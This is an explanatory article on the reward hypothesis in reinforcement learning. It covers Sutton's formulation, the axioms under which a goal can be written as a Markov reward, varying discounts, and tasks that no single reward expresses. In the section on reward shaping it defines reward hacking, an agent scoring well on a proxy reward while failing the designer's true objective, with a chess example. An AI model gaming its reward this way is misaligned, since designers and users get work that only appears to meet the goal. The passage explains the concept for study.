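# The reward hypothesis in reinforcement learning and how reward shaping goes wrong

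## What does the reward hypothesis claim?

The reward hypothesis is the idea that a single number, added up over time, is enough to express any goal. It comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number (the reward), and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play backgammon and Go, robots that walk and, more recently, language models. In every case somebody has to decide what earns reward. A reward that arrives only at the end of a long task gives the program little information about which actions helped, so designers often add smaller rewards for progress along the way. This practice, called reward shaping, sometimes produces a program that collects the small rewards and neglects the task.

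### A robot that collects cans

An example from the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. A mobile robot collects empty drink cans in an office and runs on a rechargeable battery. The learning program that makes its high-level decisions is the *agent*. Everything outside that program, including the office, the people in it and the robot's battery, is the *environment*.

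At each step the agent observes the *state*, which here is only the battery level, high or low. It picks an *action*: search for cans, wait for somebody to bring one or, if the battery is low, go back to base and recharge. The environment returns a new state and a *reward*, which is always a single number. Each can is worth +1. If the battery dies during a search, people have to rescue the robot, and the reward for that step is −3.

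Sutton and Barto leave the remaining quantities as letters. Suppose that a search finds two cans on average, that a wait brings one, and that each search has an even chance of using up the battery's current level. The whole problem is then this:

| Battery | Action | What follows | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | search | high or low, even odds | +2 |
| high | wait | high | +1 |
| low | search | half the time: still low | +2 |
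| low | search | half the time: flat, then rescue and a full battery | −3 |
| low | wait | low | +1 |
| low | recharge | high | 0 |

A problem of this form, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of what comes next, is called a Markov decision process.

A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses actions in each state, for instance "search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low". The *return* is the sum of the rewards over time. For a task that ends, such as a game, a plain sum will do. The robot's job has no end, and a plain sum of endless cans would be infinite, so Sutton and Barto multiply each reward by a *discount factor* γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1, once for every step of delay:

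return = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

With γ = 0.9, a can now is worth 1, a can one step later 0.9, and a can ten steps later about 0.35. A robot that waits forever, getting one can per step, has a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

The *value function* gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. The value of a state equals the next reward plus γ times the value of the state that follows, averaged over chance. For the policy of searching on a high battery and recharging on a low one, that gives two equations:

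v(high) = 2 + 0.9 × [½ v(high) + ½ v(low)]

v(low) = 0 + 0.9 × v(high)

The solution is v(high) ≈ 13.8 and v(low) ≈ 12.4. Deviating from the policy for a single step lowers the expected return. With a low battery, it falls to 11.3 if the robot searches once and to 12.2 if it waits once. With a high battery, it falls to 13.4 if the robot waits once. In problems of this kind, that is enough to show that the policy is optimal. Recharging gives no immediate reward but is still the right action, because value includes later rewards. If γ were 0, only the next reward would count, and the robot would wait for cans when its battery was low and never recharge.

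### Sutton's sentence and where it came from

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, posted the reward hypothesis on his website in 2004. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" may be "well thought of as" maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". He calls this signal reward.

Michael Littman, another reinforcement learning researcher, later gave a guest lecture on the hypothesis for an online course. *Markov Decision Processes* (Bochman, 2022), a student's notes on that course, describes how Littman adapted the adage about teaching a man to fish. In his version, giving a man a fish is traditional programming. Teaching him to fish is supervised learning, in which a program learns from worked examples. Giving him a *need* for fish and leaving him to figure out the rest is reinforcement learning.

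Sources differ somewhat on who deserves credit for the hypothesis. Sutton and Barto call it the "reward hypothesis" in their third chapter, and write in their historical notes that Littman suggested it to them. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) attribute it to Sutton in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, but Bowling and colleagues list both Sutton and Littman under it on their conference slides. The wording is probably Sutton's, and the idea is probably at least partly Littman's.

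Whoever had it first, the field came to treat it as a premise. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, compare its role to that of the Church–Turing thesis in computer science, the assumption about what counts as computable that researchers adopt before they start proving things. A good deal hangs on it. Bowling and colleagues point to John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Anyone who accepts both that definition and the reward hypothesis has to conclude that solving reinforcement learning would be sufficient for building AI. (The later slogan "reward is enough", which is about where intelligence comes from, is a separate hypothesis.)

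### Phrase by phrase

Sutton does not define "goals and purposes", so anyone who wants to prove or refute the hypothesis has to choose a definition, and the choice affects the answer. Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. When chance plays a part, the preferences are between probability distributions over histories. The lecture slides *On Tasks and Rewards* (2022) also allow a goal to be a threshold, such as reaching a destination in fewer than ten steps on average, which sorts policies into acceptable and unacceptable without ranking them within each group.

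The phrase "well thought of as" is cautious and has at least two readings. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Csaba Szepesvári (2020) reads it mainly as advice to researchers to work on single-objective problems for now, to make the fastest progress. He also gives a narrower reading, that for any problem people want an agent to solve, one reward function is enough. Only the narrower reading can be true or false. Bowling and colleagues make it exact by saying that for any goal, there should be a reward and a discount factor that rank policies in the same order as the goal does. This doesn't require the agent to work in any particular way internally.

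Agents rarely achieve the "maximisation" that the hypothesis refers to. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimated in their textbook that solving its value equations exactly would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of their day, so practical methods use approximations. They also note that an agent can try to maximise its reward without ever reaching the maximum.

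"Expected value" means the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Searching on a low battery brings +2 half the time and −3 the other half, so its expected immediate reward is −0.5. An average doesn't reflect how much outcomes vary, so a policy that yields one can at every step counts as equal to one that yields ten cans on a random tenth of the steps and none on the rest. An office manager might well prefer the steady supply, and according to Bochman's notes, Littman lists risk aversion among the possible problems for the hypothesis.

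The "cumulative sum" runs over the agent's whole future, so a sacrifice now, such as recharging, can bring more reward later. Sutton's sentence does not specify whether to discount later rewards. Bowling and colleagues let the discount factor vary from one step to the next, so a single definition covers tasks that end, tasks that continue with discounting, and tasks judged by average reward per step. A sum also requires a reward for each step. Researchers usually assume a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the latest step. A reward of +1 per can meets this condition, but a bonus for the first can from each floor does not unless the state includes a record of the floors already visited.

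The remaining phrase is "received scalar signal". A scalar is a single number, so every concern has to be measured on one scale. In the robot's case, a rescue is exactly as bad as three cans are good. Bowling and colleagues identify two possible meanings of "received". The agent might compute the reward from its own observations, as when the robot counts the cans in its bin, or an outside observer might supply it, as when a person presses a button. In the second case, the goal can belong to the designer rather than the agent. The signal doesn't have to feel like anything in either case. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* reports a 2023 discussion between Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas that distinguished reward from pleasure and pain. Taha's example is an athlete who trains through pain for a later achievement.

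### Existence, design and motivation

Taken this way, the hypothesis is that for any goal, a suitable reward exists. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) states it as the assumption that for any behaviour someone might want, there must be a reward signal that can lead an agent to learn it. The hypothesis holds only for goals that meet certain conditions, which Bowling and colleagues set out as axioms.

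Even if a suitable reward exists, designers may not be able to write it down. With a rescue penalty of 3 cans, the can-collecting robot's best policy is to recharge when its battery runs low. With a penalty of half a can, its best policy is to keep searching and let people carry it home whenever the battery dies. The best policy changes at a penalty of about three-quarters of a can. Many penalties above that would suit a designer who wants the robot to look after itself, but the designer still has to pick one and can't tell that a number is wrong just by reading it.

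A reward that seems to state the goal directly can still miss part of it. One of Sutton and Barto's exercises describes a robot in a maze that receives +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. After a while, its designer notices that it isn't getting better at escaping. This is because an escape after ten steps and an escape after ten thousand both have a return of 1, so the reward doesn't favor faster escapes. A reward of −1 for every step fixes this. According to Bochman's notes, Littman warned that this step penalty also has a weakness if there is some small chance of getting stuck and never reaching the goal, because the penalties then add up without end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy write in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions, whether people write them or a program learns them, are rarely perfect. They say that people's beliefs about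 how to reach a goal influence how they state the goal.

Another mistake is to infer from the hypothesis that a trained agent comes to *want* reward. Ordinary descriptions of the field encourage this. Taha, for example, says the hypothesis means that the aim of maximising reward drives everything an artificial agent does.

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that this does not follow. On his account, reward during training strengthens whatever computations led up to it. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin was presumably processing rubbish and bins at the time, so the reward strengthens those computations. It strengthens the pursuit of reward itself only if something like that pursuit was already present. Turner later limited the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without planning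 through a model of the world, and he had left open what happens when training starts from a language model. *When is reward ever the optimization target* relays an objection from the writer Gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner's argument does show that the definition of reinforcement learning doesn't require an agent to want reward. What a particular agent ends up wanting is an empirical question, and the answer doesn't settle whether the reward hypothesis is true.

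### Names for rewards and their failures

A *sparse reward* is zero except when the agent achieves or fails the task itself. The usual example is chess with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. Such a reward matches the goal of the game but is hard to learn from, because the agent has to judge every move from a single number at the end.

*Reward shaping* means adding rewards for intermediate progress so that the agent learns faster. Abel and Herrmann (2025) call these rewards breadcrumbs in their university lecture *Reinforcement Learning*. In their chess example, the agent receives 0.1 for capturing a pawn, 0.2 for a bishop and 0.5 for a queen.

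The *true objective* is what the designer wants, whether or not the reward expresses it. When the reward used in training differs from the true objective, it is a *proxy reward*. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on the proxy reward in a way that fails the true objective. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* uses the term for failures of this sort in reinforcement learning. The term does not imply any motive. If a chess program takes the queen and loses the game, that is reward hacking whether the program picked up a habit of capturing pieces or was deliberately running up its score.

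## Under what conditions can a goal be written as a reward?

Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward can express a goal exactly when the preferences behind it satisfy five axioms. Four of these date from the 1940s, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used them to describe rational choice under uncertainty. The fifth concerns time, and even an ordinary task like watering a plant once a day can violate it, although the fix is usually simple.

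### Goals as preferences between histories

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a ranking of histories and of probability distributions over them. One history of the can-collecting robot is "battery high, search; battery low, recharge; battery high, search." The robot can choose a policy but not a history, because its battery runs down at random times. Always searching produces a distribution with many cans and many rescues, while recharging when the battery is low produces a different one. Whoever holds the goal must prefer one of these distributions or consider them equally good.

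This definition leaves the environment out. If the office has fewer cans, different histories become likely, but their ranking stays the same. Bowling and colleagues object to the alternative of defining a goal as a list of good policies for a particular environment. They argue that an agent with such a list would have nothing left to compute beyond carrying it out, and that intelligence surely involves more than that.

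Because histories are finite, Bowling and colleagues compare two policies on an endless task by looking at the distributions of histories after one step, two steps and so on. They count the first policy as at least as good if, from some step onwards, its distribution always ranks at least as high. This rule can't rank some pairs of policies. Suppose one policy earns 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on without discounting, and another earns ½ at the first step and nothing afterwards. The first policy's total alternates between 1 and 0 while the second's stays at ½, so neither stays ahead. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, call this rule "just one choice", and a different rule might change which goals a reward can express.

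### The four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern

*Completeness* means that the ranking covers every pair of distributions. Two options can tie, as when somebody likes apples and bananas equally, but a person can't have no view on how they compare. Suppose someone must choose between a job in another city and staying near an ageing parent. If the two options tied, a slightly higher salary would break the tie. If the person is just as undecided after the pay rise, they were never indifferent, and their preferences are incomplete.

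*Transitivity* rules out cycles, such as preferring soup to salad, salad to pizza, and pizza to soup. Few people have such preferences, but a group deciding by majority vote easily can. Suppose one colleague ranks the dishes soup, salad, pizza, another ranks them salad, pizza, soup, and a third ranks them pizza, soup, salad. Soup then beats salad by two votes to one, salad beats pizza, and pizza beats soup.

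*Independence* can be illustrated with two coins that have the same chance of landing heads. The first pays an apple on heads, the second pays a banana on heads, and both pay chocolate on tails. Under the axiom, someone who prefers an apple to a banana must choose the first coin, whatever the chance of heads. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, defend this by imagining that the coin has already landed but is still covered. If it shows tails, the choice made no difference, and if it shows heads, the apple is better. According to Bowling and colleagues, however, people historically found the axiom implausible, and it led to scepticism about von Neumann and Morgenstern's first results.

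*Continuity* requires a break-even point. A commuter likes a punctual train best, a bus less and a cancelled train least. If the train is almost certain to run, the commuter goes to the station, and if it almost never runs, the commuter takes the bus. Somewhere in between, the two are equally good. A rule such as "never risk a life for any amount of convenience" has no break-even point if people mean it literally. (A theorem in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) shows that dropping continuity can lead to a ranked list of rewards instead of a single one.)

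Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these four axioms exactly when there is a *utility function*, a number for each outcome, whose expected value ranks all the distributions correctly. We can get these numbers from the break-even points. Say the punctual train has a utility of 1 and the cancelled one 0. If the commuter is indifferent between the bus and a 70% chance of a punctual train, the bus has a utility of 0.7. If a taxi breaks even at 90%, its utility is 0.9. An even chance of a taxi or a cancelled train then has an expected utility of 0.45, so this commuter should take the bus.

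The zero and unit of the reward scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Abel and Ho conclude that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences it represents.

### A reward that needs the whole history

For histories, the four axioms give a utility u(h) for every history h, and that is already enough to produce a reward. Write h·t for the history h followed by one more step t, and pay the agent the change in utility:

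r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Over three steps, the rewards add up to

[u(t₁) − u(ε)] + [u(t₁t₂) − u(t₁)] + [u(t₁t₂t₃) − u(t₁t₂)] = u(t₁t₂t₃) − u(ε)

where ε is the empty history. Everything in the middle cancels, so an agent that maximises the sum of these rewards also maximises utility. On these terms, as Bowling and colleagues point out, the reward hypothesis holds trivially.

A reward that depends on the whole history is an unsatisfying solution because it requires remembering everything that came before, which no machine with limited memory can do indefinitely. The can-collecting robot has five combinations of battery level and action, so ten steps make 5¹⁰ sequences, nearly ten million, and each could need a different reward at the end. A Markov reward needs only five numbers, one for each combination. Learning is also harder with a history-dependent reward, because what the robot learns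 about searching after one history may not hold after any other. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* gives the growth in the size of the reward function with the length of the history as a reason to doubt that history-dependent rewards are a reasonable target for learning.

### The fifth axiom

The fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, limits how a preference can change when the same step comes before both alternatives. Suppose an evening at a concert is worth 10 to somebody and a dinner is worth 5, and both now require waiting in the same queue. The queue may make both evenings worse, and it may also multiply the gap of 5 between them by some factor γ from 0 to 1. The axiom requires the queue to multiply the gap between *any* two alternatives by the same γ, but other steps can have a different γ.

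Preferences don't come with numbers attached, so Bowling and colleagues have to express gaps through lotteries. If A beats B by exactly as much as C beats D, then a fair coin toss between A and D is exactly as good as a fair toss between B and C. Uneven odds do the same for gaps that differ by some multiple. Write t·A for "first the step t, then A". The axiom is that for every step t and any distributions A and B, these two lotteries are equally good:

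- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), otherwise A

When γ(t) is 1, the odds are even, so a coin flip decides between the concert and the dinner. One of the two has to start with a queue, and the person doesn't mind which, no matter how much better the concert is.

With γ(queue) = 0.9, the person does mind which pleasure the queue delays. If the queue has a reward of −1, the queue and the concert together are worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and the queue and the dinner are worth −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5. If a fair coin decides between concert and dinner, queueing only before the concert gives an average of (8 + 5)/2 = 6.5, and queueing only before the dinner gives (10 + 3.5)/2 = 6.75, so it is better to delay the lesser pleasure. The two arrangements are equal when the odds are 10 to 9 in favour of the evening that starts with the queue, as in the axiom.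 At the other extreme, γ(t) = 0 means that nothing after the step matters, as when a game ends.

The axiom excludes steps that reverse a preference. Many people would rather have a big dinner than go for a walk, but prefer the walk after an enormous lunch. Multiplying a positive gap by a factor between 0 and 1 cannot make it negative, so a goal with this pattern can't be written as a reward unless the description of the evening includes how full the person is.

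### The Markov reward theorem

The theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there are a utility function u, a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that the expected value of u ranks every distribution correctly, the empty history has a utility of 0, and

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here the step t comes before the history h. The reward and the discount depend only on t, so the reward is Markov.

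The main part of the proof takes a few lines. In the fifth axiom, let A be a history h and let B be the empty history. Under the axiom, "t·h, otherwise nothing" is then as good as "t alone, otherwise h", at the odds given above. Setting the two expected utilities equal and multiplying by 1 + γ(t) gives u(t·h) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h). Defining the reward for t as u(t) completes the equation. The latest version of the paper also links to a formalisation in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

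Applying the equation repeatedly gives

u(t₁t₂t₃) = r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃)

If γ is 0.9 at every step, this is the ordinary discounted return. Researchers often choose a discount factor to make the mathematics or the training easier. Under the theorem, a designer who wants to match a complete set of preferences can't do this, because the preferences determine γ. They also determine the rewards up to a common scale. The designer of the can-collecting robot can assign a reward of 1 to a can and −3 to a rescue, or 10 and −30, but not 1 and −2.

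Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm for finding the rewards and discounts. It sorts the possible steps from worst to best, uses break-even odds to place them on a scale, and does the same for each step taken twice in a row. If a step is worth 10 once and 19 twice, the second occurrence adds 9, so its discount is 0.9. (A step worth exactly 0 needs a different test, because taking it twice is also worth 0.) The number of comparisons grows only slightly faster than the number of possible steps, but somebody has to make them consistently and give exact odds. That is feasible for a robot that senses only two battery levels, but a robot with a camera has so many possible observations that nobody could finish.

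### Why the discount varies from step to step

Most reinforcement learning uses a single discount factor throughout. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which no single factor works. An agent walks along a cliff forever on one of three paths, high, middle or low. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Its designer values seven plans as follows:

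| Plan | Utility |
|---|---|
| Stay on the low path forever | 100 |
| Stay on the high path forever | 50 |
| Stay on the middle path forever | 0 |
| From the middle path, jump down at once | 80 |
| From the middle path, walk one step, then jump | 70 |
| From the high path, jump to the middle, then to the low path | 70 |
| From the high path, walk one step, then make the same two jumps | 60 |

With a fixed γ, walking one step on the middle path and then jumping is worth the reward for that step plus 80γ. This must equal 70, so the reward for a step on the middle path is 70 − 80γ. By the same reasoning, the reward for a step on the high path is 60 − 70γ. The middle path's reward is larger by 10 − 10γ, which is positive for every γ below 1. An agent therefore prefers staying on the middle path forever to staying on the high path forever, the opposite of what the designer wanted. With γ = 0.9,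 staying on the middle path is worth −20 instead of 0, and staying on the high path is worth −30 instead of 50.

Letting the discount vary solves the problem. In Pitis's solution, a step on the high path has a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5, so the value of staying there forever is 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50. A step on the middle path has a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875.

The numbers in the example are contrived, and the example is less alarming because Pitis also proves that, for any fixed discount factor below 1, some reward keeps the designer's best policy optimal and gives it the right value. A fixed discount therefore does no harm to an agent that finds the best policy. But it can put the other policies in the wrong order, which matters because agents often have to settle for one of them.

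Pitis derived the varying discount from seven axioms. Four are versions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The other three are that differences in behaviour that can never occur don't matter, that taking an action doesn't change preferences between plans, and that the distant future counts for less and less. The discount can exceed 1 at some steps if it shrinks in the long run.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh simplified Pitis's approach by comparing finite sequences of states and actions instead of pairs of a starting state and a policy. They needed only one extra axiom, *memorylessness*, which means that how an agent reached a state has no bearing on which future is better from there. The result is a reward for each step and a positive multiplier on everything that follows. To get a plain sum of rewards, in which every multiplier is 1, they needed a stronger axiom, *additivity*. Roughly, it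 lets an agent improve one part of a sequence while ignoring the parts already settled.

For some goals, such as winning at chess, only the final result counts, whereas gymnastics judges score the whole routine. When only the result counts, the utility of a sequence is φ(last state) − φ(first state) for some function φ of states, so every route between the same two states has the same utility.

Bowling and colleagues connected these results to their own by proving that their fifth axiom is equivalent to additivity when γ is 1 and to memorylessness when γ can be any positive number. Keeping γ at or below 1 excludes some memoryless goals, such as a quiz with a bonus round after which all points count double. But if each later observation shows that the bonus has begun, the reward can be twice as large from then on. Bowling and colleagues also dropped the assumption that the agent sees the full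 state of its environment, so their theorem covers agents with only partial observations.

### A task that no Markov reward expresses

Before the theorem, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* examined the hypothesis in terms of behaviour. In its thought experiment, a designer named Alice must use a reward to convey a task to a learning agent named Bob. The environment is finite, Alice knows it completely, and its discount factor is given.

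Alice's task can take one of three forms: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies from better to worse, or an ordering of trajectories, which are fixed-length sequences of states and actions. An ordering can specify more than a single goal can. On a small grid with a fire in one square and a flag in another, the goal "reach the flag as fast as possible" picks out the best policy but doesn't distinguish between standing still and walking into the fire, even though Alice would presumably prefer that Bob stand still.

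For each of the three forms, there are tasks that no Markov reward can express. The simplest has two states and two actions, and the agent must take a different action in each state. Suppose a household robot has to water a plant exactly once a day. It can water the plant (a₁) or leave it alone (a₂), first in the morning (s₀) and then in the evening (s₁). The two acceptable policies are to water only in the morning or only in the evening. Watering both times or not at all kills the plant.

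The return for a day is the morning reward plus γ times the evening reward. Compare two policies that both water in the morning. The acceptable one leaves the plant alone in the evening, so it needs

r(s₀,a₁) + γr(s₁,a₂) > r(s₀,a₁) + γr(s₁,a₁)

and therefore r(s₁,a₂) > r(s₁,a₁). Now compare two policies that both leave the plant alone in the morning. The acceptable one waters in the evening, so it needs

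r(s₀,a₂) + γr(s₁,a₁) > r(s₀,a₂) + γr(s₁,a₂)

and therefore r(s₁,a₁) > r(s₁,a₂). Both can't be true. Changing γ doesn't help, and neither does changing the morning rewards, which cancel.

If the instruction is instead "water at least once", no Markov reward can make the three acceptable policies equal to each other and better than never watering, because making those three equal gives never watering the same value. A reward of 1 for each watering ranks all three above never watering, but it also makes watering twice the robot's best policy. Alice can separate good policies from bad here only by ranking some good policies above others, although she has no such preference.

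The "exactly once" task breaks the fifth axiom in the same way as the enormous lunch. If the plant was watered in the morning, leaving it alone is better than watering it again, but if it wasn't, watering it is better. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* gives a similar example, in which a robot on a grid must go all the way round an obstacle in either direction. Whether a clockwise move is good depends on which way the robot was going before.

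If Alice is happy with just one of the acceptable policies, she can avoid the problem. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that giving a reward of +1 for every action that agrees with a chosen policy and −1 for every other action always makes that policy optimal. She could reward the robot for watering in the morning and for leaving the plant alone in the evening. The problem remains if she wants to let the robot choose the time.

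### Remembering the morning

A better repair is to let the state include what happened in the morning. The evening then splits into two states, "already watered" and "not yet watered", and the reward can treat them differently:

| Morning | Evening | Evening reward |
|---|---|---|
| water | leave alone | 1 |
| leave alone | water | 1 |
| water | water | 0 |
| leave alone | leave alone | 0 |

With no reward in the morning, both acceptable policies have a return of γ and both unacceptable ones have a return of 0. The reward is Markov again, because the latest state now contains the one fact about the past that matters. The robot could use a sensor to detect whether the soil is wet, so it doesn't need a memory.

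Researchers have automated this kind of repair. *Rewarding Behaviors* describes an algorithm that takes rewards stated in a logic of past events and adds to the state whatever information is needed to make them Markov. Bowling and colleagues credit *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) with a simple procedure that resolves the two-action example.

Pitis gives a general method that treats two histories as the same state if they end in the same place and lead to the same preferences about the future. For the plant, this gives two evening states. For a bonus on the first can from each floor, the state must include a record of the floors already visited, which means up to 1,024 combinations in a building with ten floors. Some goals require infinitely many states, which amounts to remembering the whole history. Whether the method is practical therefore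 depends on how much of the past matters, and for many everyday goals a small record is probably enough.

### States that the agent never reaches

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* contains a second counterexample, which looks similar but has a different cause. There are again two states and two actions, but the agent starts in the first state and stays there whatever it does. Alice accepts only one policy, which specifies an action in each state. She rejects a policy that differs from it only in the second state, but the agent never reaches that state, so both policies produce the same history. No reward can give the accepted policy a higher return than the rejected one.

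Suppose the can-collecting robot runs on a mains cable, so its battery never gets low, but Alice still insists on a policy that *would* recharge if it did. Her demand violates an assumption that Bowling and colleagues make before introducing their five axioms, that a preference between policies depends only on the histories they produce. It is consistent with the axioms themselves. Pitis rules out such demands with his axiom about differences that can never show up.

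Alice may have a good reason to care, since people do unplug cables. But if that can happen, the battery can run low, and even a tiny chance of that is enough for a reward to favour the policy that recharges. This makes the second counterexample much less troubling than the plant example, where every state occurs every day. More memory would not help with the second counterexample, because its two policies produce the same history.

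### Checking a task and building its reward

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney et al.) gives an algorithm for each of the three kinds of task, so Alice doesn't have to work out by hand whether hers is expressible. Each algorithm calculates how often the agent can expect to take each action in each state under every relevant policy, with later visits discounted. A policy's value is the sum of these expected visits, each multiplied by its reward. Since only the rewards are unknown, "this policy must beat that one" becomes a linear inequality. Linear programming, a standard method for such problems, finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or establishes that none exist. For the plant, the two inequalities contradict each other, so the algorithm would report that no suitable reward exists.

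An environment with 20 states and 3 actions has about 3.5 billion deterministic policies, too many to compare one by one. For sets of acceptable policies, the algorithm needs only their neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. Each acceptable policy has at most 40 of these here. The neighbours are enough because an agent can make any policy optimal by improving it one state at a time. A series of improvements that starts outside the acceptable set must pass through a neighbour before entering it. If the acceptable policies have higher value than all the neighbours, they therefore also have higher value than every other unacceptable policy.

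The algorithms run in polynomial time when rewards can be any number. If rewards are limited to a few fixed values, such as 0 and 1, one version of the problem becomes NP-hard, which means no efficient method is known.

To see how common inexpressible tasks are, the team drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, using small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some of the sets were inexpressible. The share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, which fits the plant example, where the two acceptable policies disagree in every state. Inexpressible tasks are therefore not confined to specially constructed cases, but the experiment doesn't measure how often they come up in practice, because people don't choose their goals by drawing policies at random.

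Another experiment tested a reward that the algorithm had built for the grid with the fire and the flag, where the robot slips sideways on 35% of its moves. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious: next to the fire, the robot steers in a safe direction and relies on a slip to carry it forward. With the constructed reward, a standard learning algorithm soon found one of these policies. With the usual reward of +1 for the flag and −1 for the fire, it learned more slowly and settled on slightly different behaviour. The comparison is biased towards the constructed reward, since Alice had to know the right policies before the algorithm could build it.

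A reward built this way may also fail in another environment. Some tasks have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, so Alice has to know where Bob will be working. The reward in the theorem of Bowling and colleagues avoids this problem because it comes from preferences between histories, which are the same in every environment with the same observations and actions. But the theorem requires Alice to have consistent preferences about all possible histories, including many that will never happen.

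### The agent's goal and the designer's goal

The theorem as stated so far applies to what Bowling and colleagues call *subjective goals*, where the preferences concern the agent's own observations. In most applications, the preferences belong to a designer, and Bowling and colleagues call these goals *objective*. The designer has a separate stream of observations, which may include the agent's actions, footage from a camera in the corridor or complaints from the staff. The five axioms then apply to the designer's preferences between histories of these observations, and the theorem gives a reward that depends on the designer's latest observation.

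The designer can send the agent this reward and the discount separately at each step. Bowling and colleagues prefer to have the designer apply the discounts first, so that the agent only has to add up what it receives. If γ is 0.9 throughout, a can collected at the third step arrives as a reward of 0.81.

Under this arrangement, a designer who logs when the plant is watered can give the correct reward every evening, even if the robot has forgotten what happened that morning. The forgetful robot can still do an acceptable job by learning to water every morning and never in the evening. If a neighbour sometimes waters the plant before breakfast, however, no fixed routine is right every day. The robot still receives the correct reward, but it can't see whether the plant has already been watered, which the reward depends on.

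Objective goals are set by the agent's designer, but a commercial product usually has several designers. Each may rank the outcomes consistently, yet a majority may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No reward can express such cyclic preferences, even one that depends on the whole history.

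## Which goals does a single reward leave out, and does it matter?

Several kinds of goal conflict with the conditions for a Markov reward: limits on averages, some forms of caution, strict priorities, incomparable values and demands to keep options open. A Markov reward can express many of these goals if the state description includes more information. Some look less reasonable once you work out how an agent pursuing them would act. A few are sensible, but a reward represents them poorly.

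### Limits on an average

Engineers often want to maximise one quantity while keeping another within a limit. Bowling and colleagues use an example with two actions to show that such a goal can violate independence, the axiom that mixing two options with the same third option never changes which is better.

Suppose a cleaning robot works two shifts a day, and in each it can clean loudly (L) or rest (R). The robot should clean as much as possible while keeping its average quietness score at zero or above. These numbers fit the example:

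| Day | Cleaning | Quietness |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 2 | −1 |
| LR or RL | 1 | 0 |
| RR | 0 | +1 |

Option A is a fair coin toss between RL and RR, which averages 0.5 on both scores. Option B is LL for certain, which breaks the limit, so A is better. The ranking reverses if each option is replaced with an even chance of that option or RR. A's mixture averages 0.25 for cleaning and 0.75 for quietness. B's averages 1 for cleaning and 0 for quietness, which is within the limit, so B's mixture is better.

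The goal breaks continuity too. RL is better than RR, and RR is better than LL. But a lottery between RL and LL breaks the limit if LL has any chance at all, so no odds make the lottery exactly as good as RR. (Bowling and colleagues' own example of this treats RR as breaking the limit, which contradicts their independence example, but the conclusion stands.)

No weighting of quietness against cleaning makes the robot prefer one loud shift a day to everything else. If a point of quietness counts for less than a point of cleaning, LL is the best day. If it counts for more, RR is best. If the two count equally, all four days tie.

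Whether to give up the goal or the axiom depends on the reason for the limit. If the neighbours tolerate one loud shift a day but never two, the limit applies to each day separately, and the problem resembles that of the plant that needs watering exactly once. The state can record whether the robot has already worked a loud shift that day, and the reward can penalise a second. A yearly noise limit can be handled the same way, with a running total in the state.

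Adding memory doesn't let a single reward express a limit on a probability, such as "at most a 1% chance of injuring somebody". A plan with a 2% chance of injury breaks this limit, but a coin toss between that plan and a harmless one meets it, because the overall chance is 1%. If the coin selects the dangerous plan, the chance is still 2%. It seems better to give up the literal limit and decide how bad an injury is compared with the benefits. People may still prefer a limit because they can't agree on that comparison, or because they want a practical safeguard.

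### Caution about risk

In another example from Bowling and colleagues, the goal penalises variation in total reward. The agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it always chooses the opposite of the first reward, its total is always 1, with a variance of 0.

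Suppose an agent receives a first reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses 0 or 1 as its second reward. Each policy's score is the mean of its total reward minus k times the variance. Always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − 0.25k, and choosing the opposite of the first reward scores 1, so the second policy scores higher once k exceeds 2. To follow it, the agent has to remember the first reward. If the state doesn't record that reward, no Markov reward can make this policy better than every policy that ignores the past.

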